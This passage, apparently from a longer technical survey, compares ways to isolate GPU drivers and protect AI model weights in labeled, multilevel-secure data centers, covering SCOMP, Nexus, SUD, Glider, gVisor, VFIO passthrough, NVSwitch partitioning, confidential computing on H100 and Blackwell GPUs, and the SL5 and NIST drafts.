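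*SFEP Subsystem Specification* (Bonneau, Carnall and Hall, 1976) gave rules for labeling devices on a communications computer with the same protection module. The Air Force ended the project early and never approved the specification, but its reasoning also applies to GPUs. The specification treated every device operation as both a read and a write, because any command may return status information and change the device's state. A program therefore needed exactly the same label as the device. Only one program could hold a device at a time, and the kernel could change the device's label for the next program. A site that gives each GPU one label at a time follows nearly the same rule.

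The specification also required verification of the communication-line controller's firmware. For premapped transfers, the firmware must not be able to change the memory address, the length or the direction. Even for mapped transfers, it must not be able to change the device's identity or the flag that told the module to translate the address. PCIe devices raise the same concern today, because the IOMMU relies on the identifier in each request and normally accepts addresses that an ATS device marks as already translated.

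Broadbridge and Mekota set a design limit of 25 percent on how much the module could slow the machine. Evaluators gave SCOMP its A1 rating in December 1984. In *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*, Padilla and Benzel (1985) report that Honeywell's system met every A1 requirement and that all flaws found in testing had been corrected, but they do not guarantee that none remained. *Analysis of a kernel verification* calls SCOMP the first commercially available operating system with formal verification.

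SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines of code. GEMSOS, another A1 system of the time, ran on standard Intel processors without a protection module, so its drivers had to stay in the kernel, where every new driver added code to verify. SCOMP's software line survives in STOP, which BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises as less than a tenth the size of the Linux kernel. That still leaves room for far more code than SCOMP had.

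SCOMP's design does not carry over directly to GPUs. The 1976 specification allowed one operation at a time on each device, while a GPU works through queues of commands from several programs. A GPU also keeps data in its own memory, which a check between the device and main memory doesn't cover.

### Nexus: a specification for each device

*Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, 2008) showed how to check drivers in software, at a time when few ordinary computers had an IOMMU. The drivers ran as unprivileged processes on Nexus, a research operating system from Cornell University.

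A driver on Nexus can write to its device only through a trusted component, the reference validation mechanism, which checks each request against a safety specification for that model of device. The specification describes the states the device can be in and the operations it may perform in each. When a driver gives a network card the address of a buffer, for example, the specification can require that the buffer lie in memory the driver is allowed to use. If the driver breaks a rule, Nexus terminates it and resets the device.

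Unlike an IOMMU, this method can stop a driver from flooding the processor with interrupts and block commands that might damage hardware. A specification for the V100 could block the memory overclock that nvdriver applies by default.

Williams and colleagues adapted drivers from Linux 2.4.22 for a network card, a sound card, a disk and a USB mouse. The network driver moved data about as fast as a trusted Linux driver for the same card, but used more processor time.

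In Nexus, the TCB includes the specifications, the compiler that turns them into checks, the validation mechanism and the device itself. For a GPU, the specification would be the hardest part. Each command in a GPU's queue can contain memory addresses, so Nexus would have to check every write to the queue, and checked memory is much slower than unchecked. CUDA programs write to these queues directly to avoid that kind of delay. Nexus could skip the check if it trusted the GPU's page tables, but then the code that sets up those tables would need the same scrutiny.

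Williams and colleagues also noted that some devices, including 3D graphics cards, run their own programs and firmware, which must be trustworthy. They suggested checking signatures on this code, but their prototype did not check them.

### SUD: Linux drivers in ordinary processes

Boyd-Wickizer and Zeldovich, in *Tolerating Malicious Device Drivers in Linux*, objected in 2010 that precise, trustworthy specifications are rarely available for real devices. If a specification is wrong, a malicious driver may find a sequence of permitted commands that makes the device overwrite the kernel. Their system, SUD, needs no knowledge of the particular device and relies on hardware checks:

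- The IOMMU limits the host memory that the device can reach.
- PCIe switches stop the device from sending requests directly to other devices.
- The kernel controls which interrupts the device can send and can block them.

SUD runs each driver in its own process under its own user ID. A library imitates the inside of a Linux kernel, so existing drivers work without source changes. SUD adds two modules, with 4,000 lines in total, to the real kernel. One gives the process safe access to its device, and the other passes requests between the process and the rest of Linux.

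SUD ran drivers for network cards, sound cards and USB devices. On a gigabit network it matched the speed of drivers in the kernel but used 8 to 30 percent more processor time. It assumes the device follows the PCIe standard, and it can't stop a driver from damaging its own device.

Running the GPU driver in its own process would have limited the harm from GPUBreach. The false message length would have made the driver overwrite memory in that process, leaving the labels in the kernel intact. But the driver would still serve every program on the GPU, so if a Restricted training job and an Internal dashboard shared it, an attacker who took it over could pass data between them. To prevent this, a labeled site would have to run the driver process at a single label and allow only jobs with that label to use it.

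Nobody appears to have moved NVIDIA's current driver into a process this way, and it would be difficult. The unified-memory module works closely with the kernel's memory manager, so a large part of it might have to stay in the kernel. SUD also makes PCIe switches block direct transfers between devices, which many training servers use for speed.

### Glider: splitting a GPU driver

Unlike Nexus and SUD, *Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) deals with GPUs. It moves driver code that only helps a program use the GPU, such as code that arranges its buffers or prepares its commands, into a library inside that program. The code that protects programs from one another stays in the kernel.

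Every program has its own copy of the library, so an attacker who takes over one copy can do only what that program could already do. On a labeled system, the library would run under the program's label and stay outside the TCB, as the CUDA libraries do.

The small kernel part gives the GPU to one program at a time. To switch programs, it does the following:

1. It blocks new commands from the current program and waits for running work to finish.
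2. It saves the GPU registers that the program changed, resets the GPU's command processor and clears its caches.
3. It replaces the IOMMU's entries with those for the next program's memory.
4. It restores the next program's registers and lets that program send commands.

A switch took an average of 42 microseconds on an AMD Radeon HD 6450, not counting the wait for running work. The kernel part also divides the card's own memory into one continuous segment per program. Programs set most registers through a system call, and the kernel part rejects any register not on its list.

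The researchers built a full version for the Radeon and a proof of concept for an Intel Ivy Bridge GPU. Before comparing code size, they removed support for other GPU models from the original drivers:

| | Radeon, original | Radeon, Glider | Intel, original | Intel, Glider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted lines of code | 55,000 | 36,000 | 39,000 | 24,000 |
| Trusted lines without header files | 34,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 | 17,000 |
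| Calls that the kernel part accepts | 56 | 9 | 68 | 7 |

The number of calls fell much more than the amount of code, by 84 percent on the Radeon and 90 percent on the Intel GPU. About half of the remaining code set display modes, which was too risky on these GPUs to hand to ordinary programs. A training GPU doesn't need that code, and removing it would shrink the Radeon's trusted part to roughly 17,000 lines, not much larger than SCOMP's whole kernel.

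Glider multiplied large matrices about as fast as the original driver and small ones faster, since programs made fewer system calls. In two graphics tests, however, processor use rose from 53.7 to 75.3 percent and from 41.7 to 71.6 percent, because the library kept checking memory to see whether the GPU had finished. Starting the library took about a tenth of a second.

Amiri Sani and colleagues point out that some NVIDIA GPUs already give each process its own command queue, which reduces the TCB in a similar way. But much of the memory management and hundreds of control operations still go through NVIDIA's kernel driver and the GSP. Developers of a Glider-style driver for an H100 would have to decide which requests to the GSP an untrusted program can safely make, and they would need NVIDIA's help or a great deal of reverse engineering.

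Glider also makes it harder for processes to share GPU memory, because their separate libraries have to coordinate. Multi-GPU training depends on such sharing. The split is convenient for a labeled system, though, because the kernel part assigns the GPU. It could check the program's label when it does so, and clear the GPU's memory whenever the label changes.

### gVisor: a filter in front of the driver

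gVisor's GPU proxy leaves NVIDIA's kernel modules where they are and reduces what a program can ask of them, by forwarding only the operations that gVisor's developers have implemented. It runs in an unprivileged process written in Go, a memory-safe language.

NVIDIA changes the format of ioctl requests between driver releases, so gVisor's developers have to add support for each release. A site that wants to install an urgent driver fix may have to wait for a version of gVisor that supports it.

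The proxy should add little delay to a long training run, because it doesn't handle the commands that programs write directly to the GPU's queues. For the same reason, it can't inspect those commands.

Such a proxy could also check labels. If the dashboard and the Trojan horse converter ran in separate sandboxes, the proxy could stop them from sharing a GPU buffer by refusing to open handles from a sandbox with a different label. The site would have to write this check and keep a trusted record of which sandbox owned each handle.

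The proxy helps against malicious programs that use unusual commands, but the entire kernel driver remains in the TCB. A flaw in a permitted operation still gives the attacker access to kernel memory, and a compromised GPU can still send false data to the driver.

### Passthrough: one label per virtual machine

With passthrough, the vendor driver runs in the kernel of a virtual machine, the guest. The host kernel uses VFIO, a generic Linux component that hands a device to a process and works for many kinds of hardware:

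1. The administrator assigns the GPU to VFIO, so the host never loads NVIDIA's modules.
2. The process that runs the virtual machine opens the GPU's VFIO device file. SELinux on the host compares the process's label with the file's.
3. VFIO sets up the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only this guest's memory.
4. The guest loads NVIDIA's driver and uses the GPU much as a physical machine would.

The host then treats everything inside the virtual machine as having one label. Under a multilevel policy, the company could run a training guest at ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩ and give its virtual disks the same label. libvirt, a common tool for managing virtual machines, can give each one an SELinux label. By default it picks random categories to keep guests apart, so the administrator would have to set the sensitivity labels.

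If the Trojan horse converter runs in the training guest and uses a driver flaw to take over the guest's kernel, it can turn off any SELinux checks inside the guest and read all of the guest's data. But everything in the guest already has the same label, and SELinux on the host still stops the virtual machine from opening an Internal disk for writing. Boyd-Wickizer and Zeldovich observed that, in virtual machines generally, a malicious driver can compromise its own guest and the programs in it. Passthrough leaves that risk in place and is meant to protect everything outside the guest.

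The progress dashboard has to run in a separate virtual machine or as an ordinary process on the host. A biology evaluation at ⟨Restricted, {Weights, Bio}⟩ has to run in another guest, and the host can attach the checkpoint's disk to that guest as read-only. The host's label rules permit this because the evaluation's label dominates the checkpoint's.

GPUBreach would likewise compromise only the guest, because the queue for messages from the GSP and the kernel that the overflow damages are both in guest memory. The attacker would need a second flaw, in the host's virtualization software or hardware, to reach the host's labels. The attacker also couldn't use flipped bits to steal another label's data from the GPU, because the GPU holds only one label's data.

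With passthrough, the host's Linux system and its virtualization code remain in the TCB, and both have had serious flaws. The GPU and its firmware also remain in it, partly because the next guest may have a different label. Before reassigning a GPU, the host has to reset it and rely on the reset to remove the old data and any changes a hostile guest made. Anything a guest managed to install that survived the reset could attack the next guest.

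Passthrough also rules out the fastest IOMMU and ACS settings for direct PCIe transfers. If the guest has its own InfiniBand card, the guest's kernel sets up the queue pairs, so the host's SELinux no longer checks which partition each job uses. The subnet manager has to restrict the card to the partitions for the guest's label instead.

GPU work usually runs only slightly slower in a virtual machine, because the guest's programs write to the GPU's queues without involving the host. But the host normally has to keep all of the guest's memory in place, because the GPU might access any of it, so unused parts can't go to other guests. Cloud companies already rent out virtual machines with eight GPUs, and customers combine many of these machines for large training runs.

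### Who controls the NVLink switch?

On a typical eight-GPU training server, the GPUs exchange data through shared NVSwitch chips, so passing only the GPUs through to guests is not enough. Some software must also set up the switches and, if guests with different labels use them at once, keep those guests apart.

| Arrangement | Who controls the switch | Effect on the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| One guest has all eight GPUs | The guest, which runs NVIDIA's Fabric Manager | Switch software stays outside it, but the host must reset the switch between labels |
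| Several guests divide the GPUs | A separate service virtual machine | The service machine and its NVIDIA software join it |
| Several guests share individual GPUs | The host | NVIDIA's switch software on the host joins it |
| GPUs in a GB200 rack | The rack's operator, with software on the switch units | The switch units and their software join it |

The simplest arrangement is to give one guest the whole server. A guest that misconfigures the switch can then disrupt only its own work, because no other guest is connected to that switch. This suits large training runs, which use all eight GPUs anyway.

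If the company divides the server, it must keep the switch away from the guests that do the work. Suppose it wants to give four GPUs to the training job and four to a biology data pipeline. NVIDIA's shared-switch arrangement works as follows:

1. The host passes the switch to a small service virtual machine, which runs Fabric Manager.
2. The host's management software asks Fabric Manager to activate two partitions of four GPUs. Fabric Manager sets up the switch so that data can travel only within each partition.
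3. The host starts the two guests and passes four GPUs to each.
4. When a guest stops, the host deactivates its partition and resets its GPUs before using them again.

The working guests can't change the partitions. But the switch doesn't use sensitivity labels, so the management software has to match every partition to the right guest. An attacker who controlled the service machine could connect the two groups of GPUs, and a hostile pipeline guest might then read the training job's GPU memory. NVIDIA's switch software is therefore back in the TCB. This is still an improvement on a host driver, because the switch software runs in a virtual machine and can't overwrite the host kernel directly.

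In a GB200 rack, the NVLink switches are in separate units outside the servers, so even a guest that holds all four of its host's GPUs depends on the rack operator's software to separate it from the other 17 hosts. Partitions stop direct reads between groups of GPUs, but only a single label for the whole rack rules out timing leaks over NVLink.

### Why sharing one GPU brings the vendor's code back

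Passthrough works without a vendor driver on the host because each GPU has only one guest. If two guests share a GPU, neither guest's driver can have full control of it. Each driver would try to start the GPU, allocate its memory and set its clock speed, and either guest could read the other's data. Trusted software must divide the GPU between them, and that software must handle the details of that GPU's hardware.

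Amiri Sani and colleagues describe gVirt, an early system for sharing Intel GPUs that divides the work the same way later products do. Guests directly access the parts of the GPU that affect speed most. When a guest tries to use a sensitive part, privileged code on the host intercepts the attempt and imitates the expected response.

NVIDIA's equivalent is the Virtual GPU Manager, which includes kernel modules and a service on the host. Each guest runs NVIDIA's ordinary driver and sends most of its commands straight to the GPU, but it sends requests to the manager for operations such as setting up memory. A hostile guest controls what those requests contain, so the manager has to validate them as carefully as a host driver should validate ioctls. The critical flaw NVIDIA disclosed in this software in September 2026 shows that the danger is real.

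Newer hardware reduces the manager's work but doesn't remove it. One GPU can appear to the host as several PCIe devices, each with its own IOMMU tables, and MIG can give each guest separate GPU memory. Vendor software on the host still has to create and assign these divisions. Nova's smaller host driver would also remain in the TCB.

Sharing a GPU mostly benefits small jobs, such as evaluations and experiments, that would otherwise leave much of it idle. A company could let guests with the same label share a GPU and give guests with different labels separate ones. A flaw in the manager could still endanger the whole host, so servers that share GPUs this way should hold only one label's data.

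### The designs compared

The table describes each design without the additions a site could make, except where it marks them. In every row, the guest or program trusts the host, which confidential virtual machines are meant to change.

| Design | Where the label check sits | What remains in the TCB | If the driver is compromised | Can large training jobs run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | In the kernel, when it grants a device to a program | Small kernel, other trusted software, protection module, device firmware | The attacker gets that program's access | No, it predates modern GPUs |
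| Nexus | The site could add one for each driver process | Kernel, validation mechanism, device specifications and their compiler, device | The attacker may get data from every program using the device | No GPU version |
| SUD | The site could add one for each driver process | Linux, SUD's two modules, IOMMU, PCIe switches, device | The attacker may get data from every program using the device | No GPU version |
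| Glider | The site could add one where the kernel part assigns the GPU | Linux, the kernel part of the driver, IOMMU, GPU | In the library, the attacker gets one program's access; in the kernel part, everything | No, only prototypes for two older GPUs |
| gVisor's GPU proxy | SELinux on the host, plus any check the site adds to the proxy | Linux, gVisor, all of the vendor's kernel modules, GPU and firmware | The attacker gets everything on the host | Yes on one server; across servers, gVisor must also support the network card |
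| Passthrough of a whole server | SELinux on the host, for each virtual machine | Linux and its virtualization code, IOMMU, GPU and switch firmware, reset procedure | The attacker gets one guest, with one label | Yes |
| Passthrough of part of a server | SELinux on the host, and the software that assigns switch partitions | As for a whole server, plus the service machine that controls the switch | The attacker gets one guest, with one label | Yes, but each guest has fewer GPUs on fast links |
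| Virtual GPUs | SELinux on the host, for each virtual machine | As for passthrough, plus the vendor's manager and, on NVLink servers, its switch software | In the guest driver, the attacker gets one guest; in the manager, possibly the whole host | Possible, but large jobs gain nothing from sharing |

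## Can the GPU itself protect data from a compromised host?

Passthrough protects a host from its guests, but an attacker who takes over the host kernel can still turn off SELinux there and read the checkpoint from the guest's memory or from the GPU. Confidential computing assumes that the host's kernel, hypervisor and administrators may all be hostile, so it relies on the processor and the GPU to protect the data from them.

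NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have offered protection for data against a compromised host since the H100. Researchers who examined an H100 found that a hostile host could see and disturb some control traffic, but they reported no way for it to read a model's parameters. The data's owner still has to trust NVIDIA's firmware and kernel driver. The protection also covers the whole virtual machine, regardless of the labels on the programs inside it.

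### Graviton: page tables the driver can't write

On an ordinary GPU, the host's driver writes the GPU's page tables, so a hostile driver can give one program access to another's memory. In *Graviton* (2018), Volos, Vaswani and Bruno proposed giving that job to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives commands from the host. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), *Graviton* was the first work on protected execution on GPUs and similar hardware.

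Graviton's designers assumed an attacker who controls the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor, and who can also tap the wires between the GPU and the processor. The user's program and its CUDA library run in an enclave, a part of main memory that the processor protects from the operating system. The design works as follows:

1. **Identity.** The manufacturer burns a secret key into each GPU. At startup the GPU creates a fresh signing key and uses the secret key to vouch for it.
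2. **Opening a channel.** The program sends a public key to the GPU by way of the driver. The command processor creates a channel key, encrypts it so that only the program can read it, and signs the reply.
3. **Sending commands.** The program encrypts its commands with the channel key and numbers them, so the driver can't read, change, repeat or reorder them.
4. **Allocating memory.** The driver still chooses which free page to use, but it has to ask the command processor to enter the page in the page tables. The command processor refuses if the page belongs to another program.
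5. **Copying data.** The program encrypts its data inside the enclave. The GPU fetches the encrypted copy by DMA, and a small program on the GPU checks and decrypts it.
6. **Freeing memory.** The driver needs the program's authorization to take a page back. If the program has crashed, the driver can close its channel without authorization, but the command processor clears the pages first.

A hostile driver can stop a job but can't read its data. The command processor keeps its list of page owners in a part of GPU memory that neither the host nor ordinary GPU programs can reach. On a GPU with 6 GB of memory, the list takes up about 12 MB.

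This design comes close to a reference monitor for GPU memory. The command processor checks every page-table change, the driver can't bypass it, and the clearing in step 6 satisfies the object-reuse rule. But the command processor compares only owners' keys, and a labeled system would need it to compare labels as well.

Volos and colleagues could not change the command processor of a real GPU, so they emulated their new commands in software on two older NVIDIA cards. They estimated slowdowns of 17 to 33 percent on two small neural networks and an option-pricing program, mostly from encryption. The lowest figure assumes a hardware encryption engine, which those cards lacked. The researchers also had not yet moved the program into an enclave.

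These designs left side channels out of scope. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) objected that this leaves a serious gap, and showed that the timing of a program's GPU work was enough for an attacker to work out what kind of image it was classifying.

### How NVIDIA's design starts up

NVIDIA's version needs a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP provides. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the host never has. The host passes the GPU through to this guest, where the driver runs, and NVIDIA tells administrators not to install the driver on the host.

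NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the GPU's side works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest from patents, the open kernel modules and experiments on an H100. When a guest starts using the GPU, the following happens:

1. A small security processor on the GPU starts from code fixed in the chip, which checks the signature on the processor's own firmware.
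2. The driver in the guest supplies the GSP firmware. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part and starts it, and that part checks and starts the rest.
3. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it. An H100 uses 44 keys, with separate ones for different channels and directions.
4. A verifier program in the guest asks the GPU for an attestation report, a signed list of measurements of its firmware and settings, and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA.
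5. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The GPU signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret burned into the chip and from measurements of the firmware it has just loaded. A certificate chain links this key to NVIDIA. The verifier keeps its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks an NVIDIA online service for revoked certificates in the chain.

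In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register blocking by reading every location in the H100's 16 MB register space. The share of locations returning a value other than zero or an error code fell from 7.94 percent with confidential mode off to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

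### How data reaches the GPU

The processor also keeps the GPU out of the guest's private memory. To load the checkpoint, software in the guest encrypts it piece by piece and puts each piece in a staging buffer that both the host and the GPU can read. The GPU copies each encrypted piece into its protected memory and decrypts it there. To return results, the GPU encrypts them and puts them in a staging buffer for the guest to copy and decrypt.

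The parameters are unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU computes with them. NVIDIA's designers, like Graviton's, rely on the packaging to protect against physical attacks. On training GPUs, the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to cut into it to tap the connections. That argument is weaker for workstation cards, whose memory chips are mounted separately on the board.

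Large models also need links between GPUs. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode in which each confidential virtual machine gets a single GPU. A later mode for Hopper lets one virtual machine use several, but according to Gu and colleagues, it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to keep it fast. Anyone who could tap those links could read the model's parameters. On Blackwell servers such as the HGX B200, NVIDIA supports up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine and encrypts NVLink.

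Newer processors and GPUs are meant to make the staging buffer unnecessary by letting an approved GPU read the guest's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. NVIDIA's 590-series driver did not yet support this on Hopper or Blackwell. Direct access would remove a copying step but expose more of the guest's memory to a compromised GPU.

### What the owner still has to trust

Confidential computing removes the host's kernel and hypervisor from the list of software that could reveal the checkpoint. Four things stay on it:

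| Still trusted | Reason | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The guest's kernel, including NVIDIA's kernel modules | It handles the keys and the unencrypted data | Everything in the guest and on its GPUs |
| The closed firmware on the GPU | It checks, decrypts and isolates the data | Everything on the GPU |
| NVIDIA's signing keys and reference values | They determine which GPUs and firmware pass as genuine | Everything on a GPU that runs hostile firmware |
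| Intel's or AMD's protection of the guest | It keeps the host out of the guest's memory | The guest's memory, including the keys for the GPU |

The largest difference from Graviton is that NVIDIA's design trusts the GPU driver, which Graviton treats as hostile. NVIDIA's driver negotiates the keys and sets up the GPU, so it has to be in the guest's TCB. A driver flaw still endangers the whole guest, as with ordinary passthrough.

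Encryption doesn't make the driver's inputs safe either. It shows that a message came from the GSP, but a compromised GSP could still encrypt a message containing a false length. Confidential mode might make an attack like GPUBreach harder, though nobody had tested GPUBreach against it when the paper was published.

Like trusted distribution at A1, attestation can't detect a trap door in firmware that NVIDIA signed. It does detect altered firmware that a host administrator loads onto the GPU.

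The processor's protection has failed several times. Gu and colleagues cite a series of published attacks on AMD's and Intel's versions, which the companies had to fix with firmware and microcode updates. An attacker who gets into the guest's memory this way doesn't need a flaw in the GPU, because the guest's driver has full control of it. The host can also shut down the guest or take away its GPU at any time, and neither NVIDIA nor the processor makers promise availability.

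### What the H100 study found

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, giving one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine. They traced six kinds of traffic between the guest and the GPU and looked for anything a hostile host could read or change.

| Traffic | Protection | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
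| Driver requests to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Message headers and queue positions |
| Driver memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Timing, which hints at the size |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Encrypted contents | When a fault occurs |
| Unified-memory commands | Encryption, with signatures on the setup commands | Queue positions and completion signals during setup |
| Commands to clear GPU memory | Signatures only | The commands and their completion signals |
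| CUDA programs and data | Probably encrypted | Unknown, because the code is closed |

The first row describes the most serious weakness. The driver and the GSP exchange requests through queues in memory that the host can read. A table there lists the addresses of the queues' pages, and its first entry is the table's own address. A hostile host can therefore find the table by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address. It can then follow the message headers and sometimes work out what kind of request the driver made. It can't alter a request's contents, but it might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder requests by changing the queue positions.

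The flaw in memory clearing matters for the object-reuse rule. The GPU verifies the signature on each clearing command, so the host can't change what the command does. But the host can tamper with the signal that tells the driver the work is finished. A false signal might lead the driver to reuse memory before it has been cleared, though Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate a leak of old data this way.

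The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and signals as well. The study also gives some idea of how much published source code helps an evaluator. The team could add tracing code to the open kernel modules and follow the data, but for the closed-source CUDA library, which moves the parameters themselves, it could only watch which keys the library fetched and infer the rest.

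### What it costs on Blackwell

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown from confidential computing by running each workload with and without it on one server with an Intel Xeon 6767P and eight B200 GPUs. Both work at the company Confidential.ai.

| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a language model, with patched software | 1 | Under 1% |
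| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters | 8 | 10–13% |
| Serving with standard SGLang software | 1 | 35–39% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed for inference, which fits the better results. The slowdown with standard software comes mainly from how that software sends work to the GPU. Submitting one GPU program took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test imitating one step of text generation, with about 181 submissions, the step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, it took only 1.04 times as long.

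Training is slower for a different reason. The GPUs constantly exchange results over NVLink, and encrypting that traffic takes time that better software can't easily remove. Copies from main memory are limited to about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so loading a 140-gigabyte model onto one GPU would take about 14 seconds, which hardly matters in a training run that lasts weeks.

These figures come from a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so the overhead for a training run across thousands of GPUs is unknown. They also did not test whether the protection works.

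### What this adds to labels

A confidential virtual machine can keep the checkpoint secret even when an attacker controls the host kernel and ignores its labels, provided the company encrypts the checkpoint's disk too. The company could move part of the label check off the host altogether:

1. It stores the checkpoint in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The guest starts and sends the key server attestation reports from its processor and its GPUs.
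3. The key server looks up the guest's software in a list of approved systems and their labels.
4. It releases the key only if the guest's label dominates ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩.

The company has to maintain that list itself, because the reports identify hardware and software but contain no sensitivity labels. The key server then becomes part of the TCB, but a compromised host can't get the key by changing SELinux's data.

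This arrangement preserves the rule against reading up, but not the rule against writing down. If the Trojan horse converter runs in the guest, it can read the checkpoint, because the guest is entitled to, and send a copy out over the network. SELinux and the firewall on an intact host may stop it, but if the host is hostile, the converter can put the unencrypted parameters in the memory that the guest shares with the host. Attestation would catch the converter only if the measurements covered it and someone had noticed that it was malicious before approving it.

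Confidential computing doesn't separate two programs inside the same guest either. If the training job and a biology data pipeline run in one virtual machine, both depend on the guest's kernel and send requests to the same guest driver. The encryption doesn't separate them, because programs that use the same copy engine on the GPU share its keys. A labeled site should therefore give each confidential virtual machine only one label, as with ordinary passthrough.

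### What SL5 asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and government specialists, is writing a standard for protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers. The name "Security Level 5" comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report. Version 0.1 of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

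The draft requires accelerators that handle the most sensitive models to be able to deny the host access to their memory. The accelerator must control this setting itself, so that even privileged host software can't override it. The draft also requires encrypted links between accelerators, protection against physical tampering, and a signature check on every program an accelerator runs.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues judge that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor to protect the confidential virtual machine. The GPU has its own firewall against the host, but an attacker who breaks into that virtual machine gets the keys and controls what the GPU runs. They also object that commercial designs leave physical attacks out of scope.

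Even signed programs can be dangerous in combination. One program might copy data within the accelerator, and another might send results to the host. A hostile host that could choose the order in which they run might use them to extract the parameters. The draft calls this a composition attack and finds that current products have no defense against it.

The draft names Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, as a promising approach. The host loads the encrypted model and data onto the chip. The chip then cuts off the host's access to that memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before restoring access. Its firmware also checks that the planned sequence of operations is the approved one, so the host can't add an extra copy operation. Ascend-CC needs no confidential virtual machine, and its TCB includes the chip's firmware but not the host's driver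 or processor.

The researchers built Ascend-CC by changing the chip's firmware, but NVIDIA's customers can't change the firmware on their GPUs. For these customers, the draft suggests combining a workload into a few large GPU programs and verifying that the programs can't leak data, alone or together. It leaves open whether either method is practical for training.

The draft uses two measures that don't involve labels to guard against authorized software sending weights out. First, only tested and signed code may run where the weights are, which should keep out a stranger's file converter. Second, hardware limits how fast data can leave that area. At 35 kilobits per second, for example, a 140-gigabyte model would take about a year to copy out. The limit works even if an attacker controls every kernel inside, but it does little to protect small secrets such as encryption keys.

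Version 0.1 doesn't require mandatory access control, but the final standard might, because the authors expect to add most controls from existing high-security government baselines later.

### What NIST's draft covers

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists GPU hardware, firmware and drivers as part of a growing attack surface that often lacks sufficient monitoring. Its two examples are GPU memory that isn't cleared between customers and Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. It also counts firmware among the most significant threats, because firmware runs below the operating system and can survive a reinstallation.

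The NIST draft recommends confidential computing and hardware that verifies software before it starts. It doesn't mention mandatory access control or sensitivity labels, but it does recommend determining the security requirements of raw data, intermediate data and model weights separately. A company could use labels to enforce such categories. The draft is a threat analysis meant to prepare for later guidelines, so NIST could still add labels to those guidelines.
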